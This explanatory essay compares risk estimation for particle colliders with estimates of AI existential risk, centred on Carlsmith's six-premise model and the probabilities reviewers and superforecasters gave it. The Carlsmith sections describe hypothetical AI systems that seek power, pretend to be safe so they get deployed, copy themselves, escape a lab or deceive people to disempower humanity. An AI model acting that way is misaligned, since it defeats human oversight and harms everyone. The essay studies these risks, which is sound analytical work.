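In 1999, the Brookhaven laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it could destroy the Earth, and the laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the possible dangers. The revised version of their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), shows how to quantify the risk of an event that has never happened.

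One fear was that empty space might not be in its most stable state. A violent enough collision could then tip it into another one, and the change would spread at the speed of light. But cosmic rays, which include fast-moving nuclei, have been colliding throughout the history of the universe. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had calculated in 1983 that about 10^47 comparable collisions had occurred close enough for us to have felt the effects. If the chance of disaster per collision were much above 1 in 10^47, it would probably have happened already. RHIC was expected to make 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so:

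P(disaster at RHIC) < 2 × 10^11 / 10^47 = 2 × 10^−36

The other main fear concerned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the usual two kinds. A negatively charged strangelet would attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had consumed the planet. This would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough, the stable form to be negatively charged, and a collision to produce such a lump. Specialists thought each of these unlikely.

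Jaffe and colleagues checked the theory against the Moon, which cosmic rays have struck for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. But collisions on the Moon are not quite like those at RHIC. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet produced would move fast and probably break up before it stopped. Nuclei as heavy as gold are also rare among cosmic rays. The bound therefore depends on which lunar collisions count as similar enough to those at RHIC.

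| Lunar collisions counted as similar | Number so far, allowing for break-up | Upper bound on the risk from RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energy | 10^22 | 2 × 10^−11 |
| Gold on iron, at lower energy | 10^17 | 2 × 10^−6 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^16 | 10^−5 |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10^11 | 1 |

The bottom row is the closest match to RHIC and rules out nothing. The four physicists preferred the top row because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies and that iron is heavy enough. They may well be right, but the data did not determine this choice, which moves the bound by almost eleven orders of magnitude. This is the reference class problem again, and it arises here even though the field has excellent data.

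Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz used the observed rate of supernovae to calculate that the risk from RHIC was at most 2 × 10^−8. They reasoned that strangelets created in open space would be swept up into new stars and make them explode. This bound fails if a strangelet can survive long enough to do damage on Earth but decays before a star forms around it. Jaffe and colleagues thought that scenario contrived, but they conceded that observation alone could not provide a completely satisfactory limit and said that their confidence rested on the physics.

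CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, faced the same question about its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that over 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy have struck the Earth, equivalent to running the complete LHC program about 100,000 times. They too had to account for the difference in speed, since a black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth while a slower one made at the LHC might stay.

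They answered with a series of arguments, each of which applies if the one before it fails. In standard general relativity, gravity between particles is far too weak for the LHC to make black holes. If extra dimensions of space make gravity stronger, the black holes should decay almost at once. If they don't decay, most would carry an electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which both still exist. If the black holes are neutral, dense stars such as white dwarfs would have trapped those made by cosmic rays, and these stars still exist too.

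*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that Frank Wilczek, one of the four Brookhaven reviewers, gave reasons in 1999 why accelerators could not make black holes, and that advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was no conceivable threat, without giving a probability, though one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at an Oxford conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

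### Kent's criticism

Kent objected to physicists telling the public that the bounds alone were reassuring. He did not argue that RHIC was dangerous, and he thought the true risk was exactly zero if current theory is correct.

An upper bound of 2 × 10^−8 is compatible with any lower risk, so it is not an estimate. But if the bound is the only reassurance available, we have to ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were that high. Multiplying the bound by the six billion people then alive gives 120 expected deaths, and the lunar bound of 10^−5 gives 60,000. (Gowers does the same kind of multiplication for AI.) Kent doubted that any government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent answered that risk analysts normally treat a small chance of many deaths as at least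 as bad as the same expected number of certain deaths.

Some of the reassurance was wrong. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz wrote that their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and at a risk of 2 × 10^−8 each, the chance of destroying the Earth is 63%. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error." The reviewers withdrew the phrase after Kent complained, but by then the US government had authorized the experiment, partly because of the original version, as Kent understood it.

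In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at how such good physicists had made this mistake. The Moon's survival is strong evidence against a high risk at RHIC, which sounds very reassuring, but it is hardly any evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000. On the physicists' most pessimistic figures, if disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which would almost certainly have been destroyed. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets would be one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving.

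Kent derived a limit on acceptable extinction risk from British rules for nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the risk of accidents that might kill a handful of people below one in a million per year. He scaled this up to the world's population and got a limit of about 10^−15 per year, or 10^−22 if future generations count. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a much looser test, that a new risk should be smaller than the risk of extinction by asteroid, about 10^−9 per year. Kent accepted that an experiment's benefits might justify some risk, but he wanted people to agree on a limit well before the experiment, with the help of experts who had no stake in it.

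### The chance that the argument is wrong

All of these bounds assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this observation into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X|A), but what we want to know is P(X):

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

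Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Then:

P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−6

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the physicists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total risk would barely change.

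One in a thousand is a modest assumption about flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics may do better, but its calculations have failed too. In 1954 Los Alamos, the laboratory that had produced the atmospheric report, tested a hydrogen bomb that yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4–8, because the designers had left the reactions of one form of lithium out of their model. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20–40 million years old failed because the underlying theory was incomplete, since nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. A calculation can also contain a simple slip, as when NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units.

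The supernova argument for RHIC took about 30 steps. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, far higher than the argument's final figure of 2 × 10^−8. The cosmic-ray arguments also had a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that we could not have observed our own planet's destruction, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected for this and got a risk below 10^−12 per year, lower than the earlier bound, so a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that there was any danger.

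P(X|not A) is therefore the weak point in the method. It is roughly how likely we would think a disaster was if nobody had ever made the argument. If we put it at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example drops to two in a billion, only twice the report's figure. A skeptic might say that one in a thousand is far too high, because a strangelet disaster requires so many unlikely things to be true at once. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use for the LHC, and think that anyone who wants a very low one should argue for it. Years of uneventful running can't settle this, because we would expect them at either level of risk, so even here the final probability depends on somebody's judgment.

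If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The safety case for the LHC combines arguments in this way, though Kent warned that theoretical arguments and cosmic-ray bounds are not fully independent, because the bounds assume some of the same physics. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he recommended having one team argue for safety and another look for flaws in its arguments.

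### What carries over to AI

The formula also applies to AI, but with different numbers. Ord and colleagues note that a small chance of error hardly matters when the stated risk is already moderately high, and might change 10% to 10.001%. But no argument about AI extinction is nearly as secure as the physics of nitrogen, so doubts about one can raise or lower the estimate substantially. Suppose an argument gives 10% but has a 40% chance of being unsound. The total is 6.4% if we would otherwise put the risk at 1%, and 18% if we would otherwise put it at 30%.

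Doubts about the reasoning behind a very low estimate nearly always raise the estimate. Someone may have an argument that the risk is 0.001%, be 95% sure the argument is sound, and think the risk would be 10% if it isn't. Their probability of extinction should then be about 0.5%, five hundred times what the argument gives. A person who offers a tiny p(doom) needs to be extremely confident in the reasoning, or to have grounds for thinking AI would be safe even if the reasoning failed.

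The physicists' method of getting a low number is much harder to copy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could exaggerate every danger and still find a margin of safety, because they knew which quantities mattered and roughly how large each could be. Nobody knows this for the steps in Hubinger's argument. If we assume the worst at each step, that superintelligence arrives, that people lose control of it and that everyone then dies, every step gets a probability of 100%, and so does the total, which is as uninformative as the bottom row of the Moon table.

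AI also has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence. The LHC argument works because nature has already produced collisions more energetic than the LHC's, but AI companies have a long record only with systems weaker than the ones people fear. That record can put an upper bound on the risk from similar systems used in similar ways, but extending it to superintelligence requires a further argument. The danger from AI also depends partly on what companies and governments do, whereas the way nitrogen reacts doesn't depend on anyone's decisions.

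*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) treats this as a difference of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to get their probabilities from experts' qualitative judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think policy should rest on past records or on derivations like the physicists', not on subjective probabilities. The *Challenger* comparison makes the gap look smaller than it is, since shuttles had flown before and engineers could inspect the parts that worried them. But the paper is right that decisions about AI have to be made even if no one ever finds an argument like the cosmic-ray one.

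Kent's question about acceptable risk does apply to AI, and answering it doesn't require a precise estimate. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, whether the risk was 0.5%, 1% or 3%. Hubinger's 10% is five million times the supernova bound that Kent found inadequate. That ratio doesn't compare two measured risks, because Hubinger's figure is a personal credence and the supernova bound is an upper limit. But even a thousandth of Hubinger's figure would be far above both the limit Kent worked out and the looser asteroid test.

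## Joe Carlsmith's six premises

No physical theory covers AI takeover, but a forecaster can still list the claims that together imply catastrophe and give each a probability. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the fullest published derivation of this kind. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it while working for Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk. He estimated a roughly 5% chance that AI systems would permanently and disastrously take power from humanity by 2070. He stated his premises clearly enough for others to assign their own probabilities. Twelve reviewers did so, mostly premise by premise, as did 21 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions.

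### The systems he considers

Carlsmith's argument covers only AI systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
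- Strategic awareness: the model they plan with represents, fairly accurately, what they could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people and their surroundings.

He calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They don't have to beat people at everything. A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plans, because it has no model of anything beyond the board.

The properties matter because power is usually useful to a system that has all of them, whatever its objective. More money, more computing power and continued existence help with almost any goal. In a March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." If such a system has the wrong objectives, it may seek power in ways its makers never intended.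 Carlsmith thinks this would be worse than an ordinary accident, such as a plane crash, because the system would work against the people trying to stop it.

### The premises and their probabilities

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the chain rule allows him to multiply them.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
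| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways when people use them than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
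| Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for timelines is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, based on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He doesn't argue for it in the report, but he invites readers who disagree to use their own number.

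For incentives, Carlsmith expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very helpful for many tasks people want AI to do. They might also appear as a side effect of making systems more sophisticated. He leaves 20% for the possibility that people do most of this work with collections of specialized systems that don't together form an APS system. He is wary of his own intuition that a given task "of course" requires planning.

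Carlsmith spends the longest on alignment difficulty. Developers train a system by selecting for behavior they can measure, but even with a good measure, the selected system may have some other objective that happened to produce the same behavior in training. In the talk, Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and produced people who care about sex, food and status, and who use condoms. But developers may be able to remove a lot of power-seeking just by training hard against any they can see. They can also limit what a system is able to do and monitor it. And the system only has to behave well in situations it actually meets, which is much easier than behaving well in every possible one. A system might pretend to be safe so that people deploy it, but Carlsmith regards this as a fairly specific behavior that developers will be looking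 for. Given these considerations, he assigns the premise a probability of 40%.

A company or government may deploy a dangerous system if the risk falls mostly on everyone else, especially if it fears that a rival will get ahead. By contrast, a company would recall a cleaning robot that killed every customer's cat. Carlsmith therefore gives high-impact failures a 65% chance if the earlier premises hold. He leaves a 35% chance that they don't happen, mainly because smaller incidents may serve as warnings, the systems may be limited in what they can do, and everyone has a strong interest in avoiding a trillion-dollar mistake.

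Damage of a trillion dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would fall far short of ending human control. Carlsmith cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. He would expect failures on this scale to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, which might be enough to keep humans in control if AI improves gradually. But misaligned systems might behave well until they had a good chance of taking control, and meanwhile copy themselves, acquire computers and hire people. Carlsmith doesn't assume that one AI suddenly gets far ahead of the others. He points out that humans as a group now dominate chimpanzees, even though no single human took over from them. He puts the probability of disempowerment at 40%.

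Carlsmith says he has not thought very much about the final premise. Someone might reject it because they expect highly intelligent beings to converge on good values, but he doubts that such beings would. He adds that people may one day be right to share power with AI systems, as long as they choose to.

Carlsmith's 5% is a probability of existential catastrophe, and he doesn't say how much of it is extinction. His six premises don't include a claim that anyone dies. He lists mass destruction and extinction among the ways that AI systems could disempower people, but also says the systems could gain most of their power peacefully, for example by selling useful services.

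### How far the answer moves

Someone who finds Carlsmith a little too optimistic might give the premises 80%, 90%, 60%, 80%, 60% and 95%. These figures raise five of his estimates by 10 to 20 percentage points, and their product is 19.7%, nearly four times his answer. Lowering the same five estimates by the same amounts gives 0.7%. Many people would struggle to defend 40% for alignment difficulty against either 20% or 60%, so the argument alone isn't enough to distinguish a risk under 1% from a risk of one in five.

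Carlsmith's own low-end and high-end inputs gave estimates from 1% or less to about 40%. He says his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind.

In May 2022, he added a note to the report saying, without explanation, that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. In the talk two months earlier, he had said that he was more worried about the four premises from incentives to disempowerment, but hadn't "really pinned down" his new estimates. He also worried that using many premises had pushed his first answer down. Adding ten points to each of those four premises would roughly double the figure, to 10.4%. Raising only alignment difficulty, from 40% to 80%, would give 10.3%. These are quite different changes of mind, and the note is compatible with both. Anyone who thought the 5% was wrong could point to the input they rejected,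 but the higher figure has no published inputs, which makes it nearly as hard to check as Hubinger's ">10%."

### Carlsmith's own doubts

Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly." He doesn't think his premises are precise enough for a prediction market. For instance, two people could disagree about whether there are "strong incentives" because they mean different things by "strong." He still prefers numbers to phrases like "significant risk," because numbers let him communicate his best guess and make disagreement more productive.

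Carlsmith raises three problems with multiplying a long list of premises. People may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the later ones as more independent than they are. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, governments in that world probably respond badly to warnings. People may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every added premise lowers the answer. Six premises at 50% each give 1.6%, while three give 12.5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this sort of error the multiple-stage fallacy. Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. A developer might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity despite having little incentive.

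For this last reason, Carlsmith calls the product a lower bound, and says he would add perhaps one or two percentage points to cover such cases. But if the six inputs are too high, the true risk could be well under 5%. He also leaves out disasters that don't involve AI systems seeking power, such as people using obedient AI to seize control.

The whole picture also feels to Carlsmith like "a very specific way things could go," and he suspects that predictions of this type are usually wrong. He spends much of his time with people who worry about AI, and he expects this to bias him. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities, but only "hazily," so a reader can't tell how much of, for example, the 60% against disempowerment comes from his reasons for expecting governments to respond well and how much from general caution.

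Carlsmith wrote an appendix with a shorter version of the argument to check whether the number of premises affected the result. He keeps the timelines premise at 65% and lowers alignment difficulty to 35%, because that estimate no longer assumes strong incentives. He combines the remaining premises into one, that misaligned systems disempower people on a catastrophic scale, and gives it 20%. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%.

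The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith already knew his first answer, tried to keep the versions consistent, and says he had become used to thinking in six premises. The shorter version should give a slightly higher answer than the original, because it covers all the same scenarios plus those without strong incentives, but it gives a slightly lower one, 4.6% against 5.1%. The gap is trivial next to his other uncertainties, but it suggests that he was aiming for about 5% rather than estimating it afresh.

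The appendix also restates the premises as ways to avoid the catastrophe, in case people think it more sensible to give low probabilities to alarming claims. Humanity avoids it if nobody can build APS systems (35%), if they can but aligned systems aren't much harder to build than misaligned ones (65% of the remainder), or if aligned systems are much harder to build but the systems don't disempower us (80% of what then remains). Together these come to about 95%. The calculation is the same as before, so restating the premises could reveal a bias only if Carlsmith had felt drawn to different numbers.

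### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review a draft. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains their comments and a summary of their probabilities. Carlsmith later added two more reviews, for a total of twelve. The overall probabilities range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of just under 3%. The table gives eight of them next to his own.

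| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad, philosopher | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel, AI governance researcher | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, economics researcher | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
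| David Wallace, philosopher of physics | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Neel Nanda, AI safety researcher | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

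Wallace and the software engineer both arrive at 2%, but they agree on very little. Wallace thinks APS systems are unlikely by 2070 and that, if they do arrive misaligned, a trillion-dollar failure is nearly certain. The engineer thinks the systems are coming and that alignment will be hard, but expects early warnings to prevent big failures. If both had given only the number, a reader would have assumed they agreed.

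Lifland's estimate is about 74 times Garfinkel's, though they never differ by more than 60 percentage points on any premise. Their biggest disagreement is over alignment difficulty, which accounts for a factor of five. Garfinkel thought it plausible that developers would find it easy to select for systems that don't seek power, and questioned the claim that most objectives make power useful. Disempowerment accounts for another factor of 2.7, timelines for 2.2, and the remaining premises together for about 2.6. The main advantage of Carlsmith's method over a single figure is that Garfinkel and Lifland can see they should discuss alignment first.

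Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, accepts Carlsmith's numbers for the middle premises but thinks the world will correct its mistakes more easily than Carlsmith expects. He compares a misaligned AI to China, which he describes as a misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. China worries him, but he thinks competition is generally very good at keeping such agents in check. The comparison assumes that no AI system gains an overwhelming lead and that AI systems don't coordinate against people. Aschenbrenner makes exceptions for a sudden leap in ability and for AI systems that all deceive people over a long period. He also gives the final premise only 50%, because he expects uncorrected systems to have values that are only slightly off, and perhaps better than ours.

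Thorstad's result is low mostly because he assigns 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment, which together divide the answer by 200,000. A figure this low has the problem that Ord and his colleagues identified in physicists' safety reports. If Thorstad allowed a 1% chance that his reasoning was unsound, and a 1% risk of catastrophe in that case, his total would be at least 0.01%, or 500 times higher.

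At least two reviewers didn't fully trust the figures they got by multiplying their probabilities for the premises. Commenting on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel says his 0.4% is just what his premises imply, and that he would have predicted "closer to a couple percent." He thinks the many premises may have biased him downward. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, partly for the same reason. The multiplied figures aren't necessarily the mistaken ones, since people can also exaggerate a risk when they estimate it directly. But anyone who believes both numbers has to explain the difference, which Carlsmith's format makes visible.

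### How people would reach safety

Lifland's main complaint is that Carlsmith asks how a catastrophe would happen, not how the world would become safe. He draws a comparison with strategy board games, where good players look for "win conditions," positions from which they are fairly sure to win. For AI, a win condition might be a world in which safe systems reliably prevent anyone from building unsafe ones. Until the world reaches that point, each new developer adds another chance of disaster. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of releasing a system that could disempower humanity, the chance that at least one would do so is about 65%. Readers who picture a single system going wrong will probably give an estimate closer to 10%.

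Carlsmith replied that focusing on good outcomes would bring in too many other issues, including misuse of AI, wars and merely mediocre futures. He agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys such systems. Lifland accepted that other risks were outside the project, but said even a forecast of obvious catastrophes needs an account of which situations would be stable.

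Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, made a similar criticism in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He used the short version of the argument and gave its premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Of the remaining 23%, 15 points are the chance that APS systems don't arrive by 2070. Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to be able to defeat humanity outright, perhaps with microscopic machines of its own design, and he expects governments to waste any warnings they get.

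Soares says that turning Carlsmith's premises around does nothing to fix the bias, because survival still appears as a list of alternatives, any of which is enough. He offers a different list, in which people survive only if they have at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and researchers take it seriously and competently. Someone who modestly gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would get a 22.5% chance of survival. (Soares stresses that they are not his own numbers.)

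The example shows that modest-looking inputs can produce a high p(doom) as easily as a low one. Carlsmith found it helpful but replied that the answer depends on whether people need all three things. There is some chance of surviving with less than 20 years, or with a research community that isn't very competent. His own list has to meet the same test, and he has a good case that it does. Almost any story of AI takeover includes trillion-dollar damage and the loss of human power. A takeover could more easily happen without the premises about incentives and alignment difficulty, but he doubts that such scenarios make up as much as half of the risk. If they did, his 5% would become 10%.

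### The superforecasters' answers

The reviewers were mostly people already interested in the subject. Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review the report and make related forecasts. They first answered alone, then debated on a shared platform and revised their forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Their medians were:

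| Premise | Superforecasters, 2023 | Carlsmith, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | 58% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 25% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 95% |
| All six | 1% | 5% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Their medians imply a 42% chance that APS systems arrive, that there are strong incentives to build them and that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones. Carlsmith's figure is 21%. They were far more optimistic about the later premises. Given the first half, their medians for the rest multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of Carlsmith's 25%. Most of the difference comes from the premise about disempowerment. They think there is only a 5% chance that people permanently lose power, even after misaligned AI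 has done a trillion dollars of damage.

Their six medians multiply to 0.2%, not 1%. The mismatch isn't necessarily an error, because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' individual products. But the 1% can't be derived from the published medians, so a critic who wants to challenge it has to go back to the individual forecasts.

They also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. That adds at least 2.4% to the risk by 2200. Oddly, they gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance of AGI. Carlsmith says the definitions differ enough to make this possible, though he isn't sure they justify so large a gap.

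Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response. The forecasters' written arguments didn't persuade him, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He had also already assumed that many thoughtful people would think the risk lower than he did. He considers the final premise largely a question of ethics, on which forecasters have no special authority. That is fair, but it explains little of the gap, since replacing the superforecasters' 40% for catastrophe with his 95% raises the product of their probabilities only from 0.2% to 0.5%. The main disagreement is over whether governments and companies could recover from a very large AI disaster. That depends at least partly on how institutions behave, and experience of forecasting politics might help there.

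### Toby Ord's one in ten

Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped develop the formula for flawed safety arguments, used only two steps to reach his estimate. In *The Precipice* (2020), he puts the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in ten. He starts from what he takes to be the overall view of experts, that there is about a one in two chance of AI outperforming people at almost every task within the century. His estimate then implies about a one in five chance that such AI leads to catastrophe. Ord supports this second step by pointing to the difficulty of aligning AI with human values, and says we shouldn't be shocked if agents that outperform us at everything took over our future.

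Carlsmith's equivalent of Ord's one in five is 7.9%, the product of his probabilities for the premises after the one about timelines. The comparison is rough because Ord considers more capable systems and a period twice as long, both of which would tend to make his figure higher.

Ord's estimate has only two steps, so small amounts of caution have less room to add up, and the worry that Garfinkel and Soares raised about Carlsmith's estimate applies less to it. But Ord's estimate is harder to criticize precisely. A critic who thinks that alignment will be hard and that governments will cope with the failures can dispute a specific number in Carlsmith's table, but in Ord's version can only say that one in five is too high.

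### What has happened since 2021

Later events bear most clearly on the premises about timelines and incentives. AI agents can now plan and carry out long tasks, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems before 2070 now looks much too high. Companies are also openly trying to build them. In one online argument, a critic mocked Carlsmith for giving only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. The critic accepted a correction from another person, who explained that the premise is about strong incentives to build a more narrowly defined kind of system. That person would still say only 90–95%, because some other kind of AI might turn out to be more useful by the time APS systems are possible.

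The evidence on alignment difficulty is less clear, because people disagree about how far the recent incidents reflect poor alignment rather than poor security. No incident so far has caused close to a trillion dollars of damage, but these incidents test Carlsmith's hope that small failures will lead people to prevent big ones. In his 2022 talk, he gave an AI that breaks out of a lab and steals cryptocurrency as an example of a mild warning. He was confident that people would notice, but less confident that they would fix the problem, and he found the response to COVID-19 discouraging. How governments and companies respond to the Hugging Face break-in is therefore evidence about both high-impact failures and disempowerment, the premises on which the superforecasters were much more optimistic than he was. Events so far provide little evidence about the final premise, which depends on what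 we value.

If we set timelines and incentives to 100% and keep Carlsmith's other numbers from 2021, the final probability rises from 5.1% to 9.9%, without any new evidence that AI is dangerous. Readers who accepted his inputs could have anticipated this increase, because they already gave those two premises a 52% chance of both being true. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith argues that people should account for such predictable changes early rather than wait until the next model frightens them. He adds that nobody should think their probability is more than 50% likely to double later, since they should already hold a higher one.

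The reviewers who agreed on 2% have different estimates after the same adjustment. Setting the timelines premise to 100% and leaving the others unchanged raises the software engineer's estimate to only 2.5%, but Wallace's to 17%.

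## Nate Silver's 2% for Trump and the dispute over multiplying stages

Carlsmith suspected that multiplying the probabilities of six premises had pushed his answer down. Nobody can check his 5% against the outcome yet, but the same method produced a famous political forecast whose outcome is known. In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and multiplied the chances of surviving each. Trump won the nomination, and Eliezer Yudkowsky used the case to argue that people should stop estimating probabilities this way.

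### Six coin flips

*Multiple stage fallacy*, an online reference article on the dispute, lists Silver's stages as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire (the first two states to vote), winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. In the second stage voters would look harder at Trump's weaknesses, and in the last one party leaders might do everything they could to stop him. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance of getting through each:

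(1/2)^6 = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

In December, Silver still thought the hardest hurdles lay ahead, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports that he gave Trump a 12 or 13% chance in early January. No state had voted, so at least four stages remained, and Silver's own assumption of a 50% chance at each stage would have implied at most 6%. By late March, Trump had passed four stages, and betting prices on prediction markets implied a 74% chance. A 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages would have implied 25%.

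Anyone could have found a problem with the forecast in August 2015. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, point out that the other candidates faced much the same hurdles and that Trump led them in the polls. If each of the 17 candidates had to win six coin flips, their chances would add up to 17/64, or 27%, although one of them was almost certain to become the nominee.

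Silver admitted in May 2016 that he had no statistical model behind the early numbers and had turned "subjective odds" into percentages. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes a passage from his post-mortem that gives 10% or 15% as a more suitable starting figure. He could get close to that without multiplying stages. Six to eight earlier candidates had seemed comparable to Trump, and all lost. A standard way to estimate a success rate from such a short record is to add one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, so no wins in eight becomes 1/10, and no wins in six becomes 1/8.

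Sam Wang, who ran a rival forecasting site at Princeton, was unimpressed by this revision in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016). He thought that choosing a starting probability takes so much judgment that "10–12%" only looks rigorous. He also doubted that Silver would have revised the number if Trump had lost. Wang had relied on polls, which had long favored Trump.

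### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

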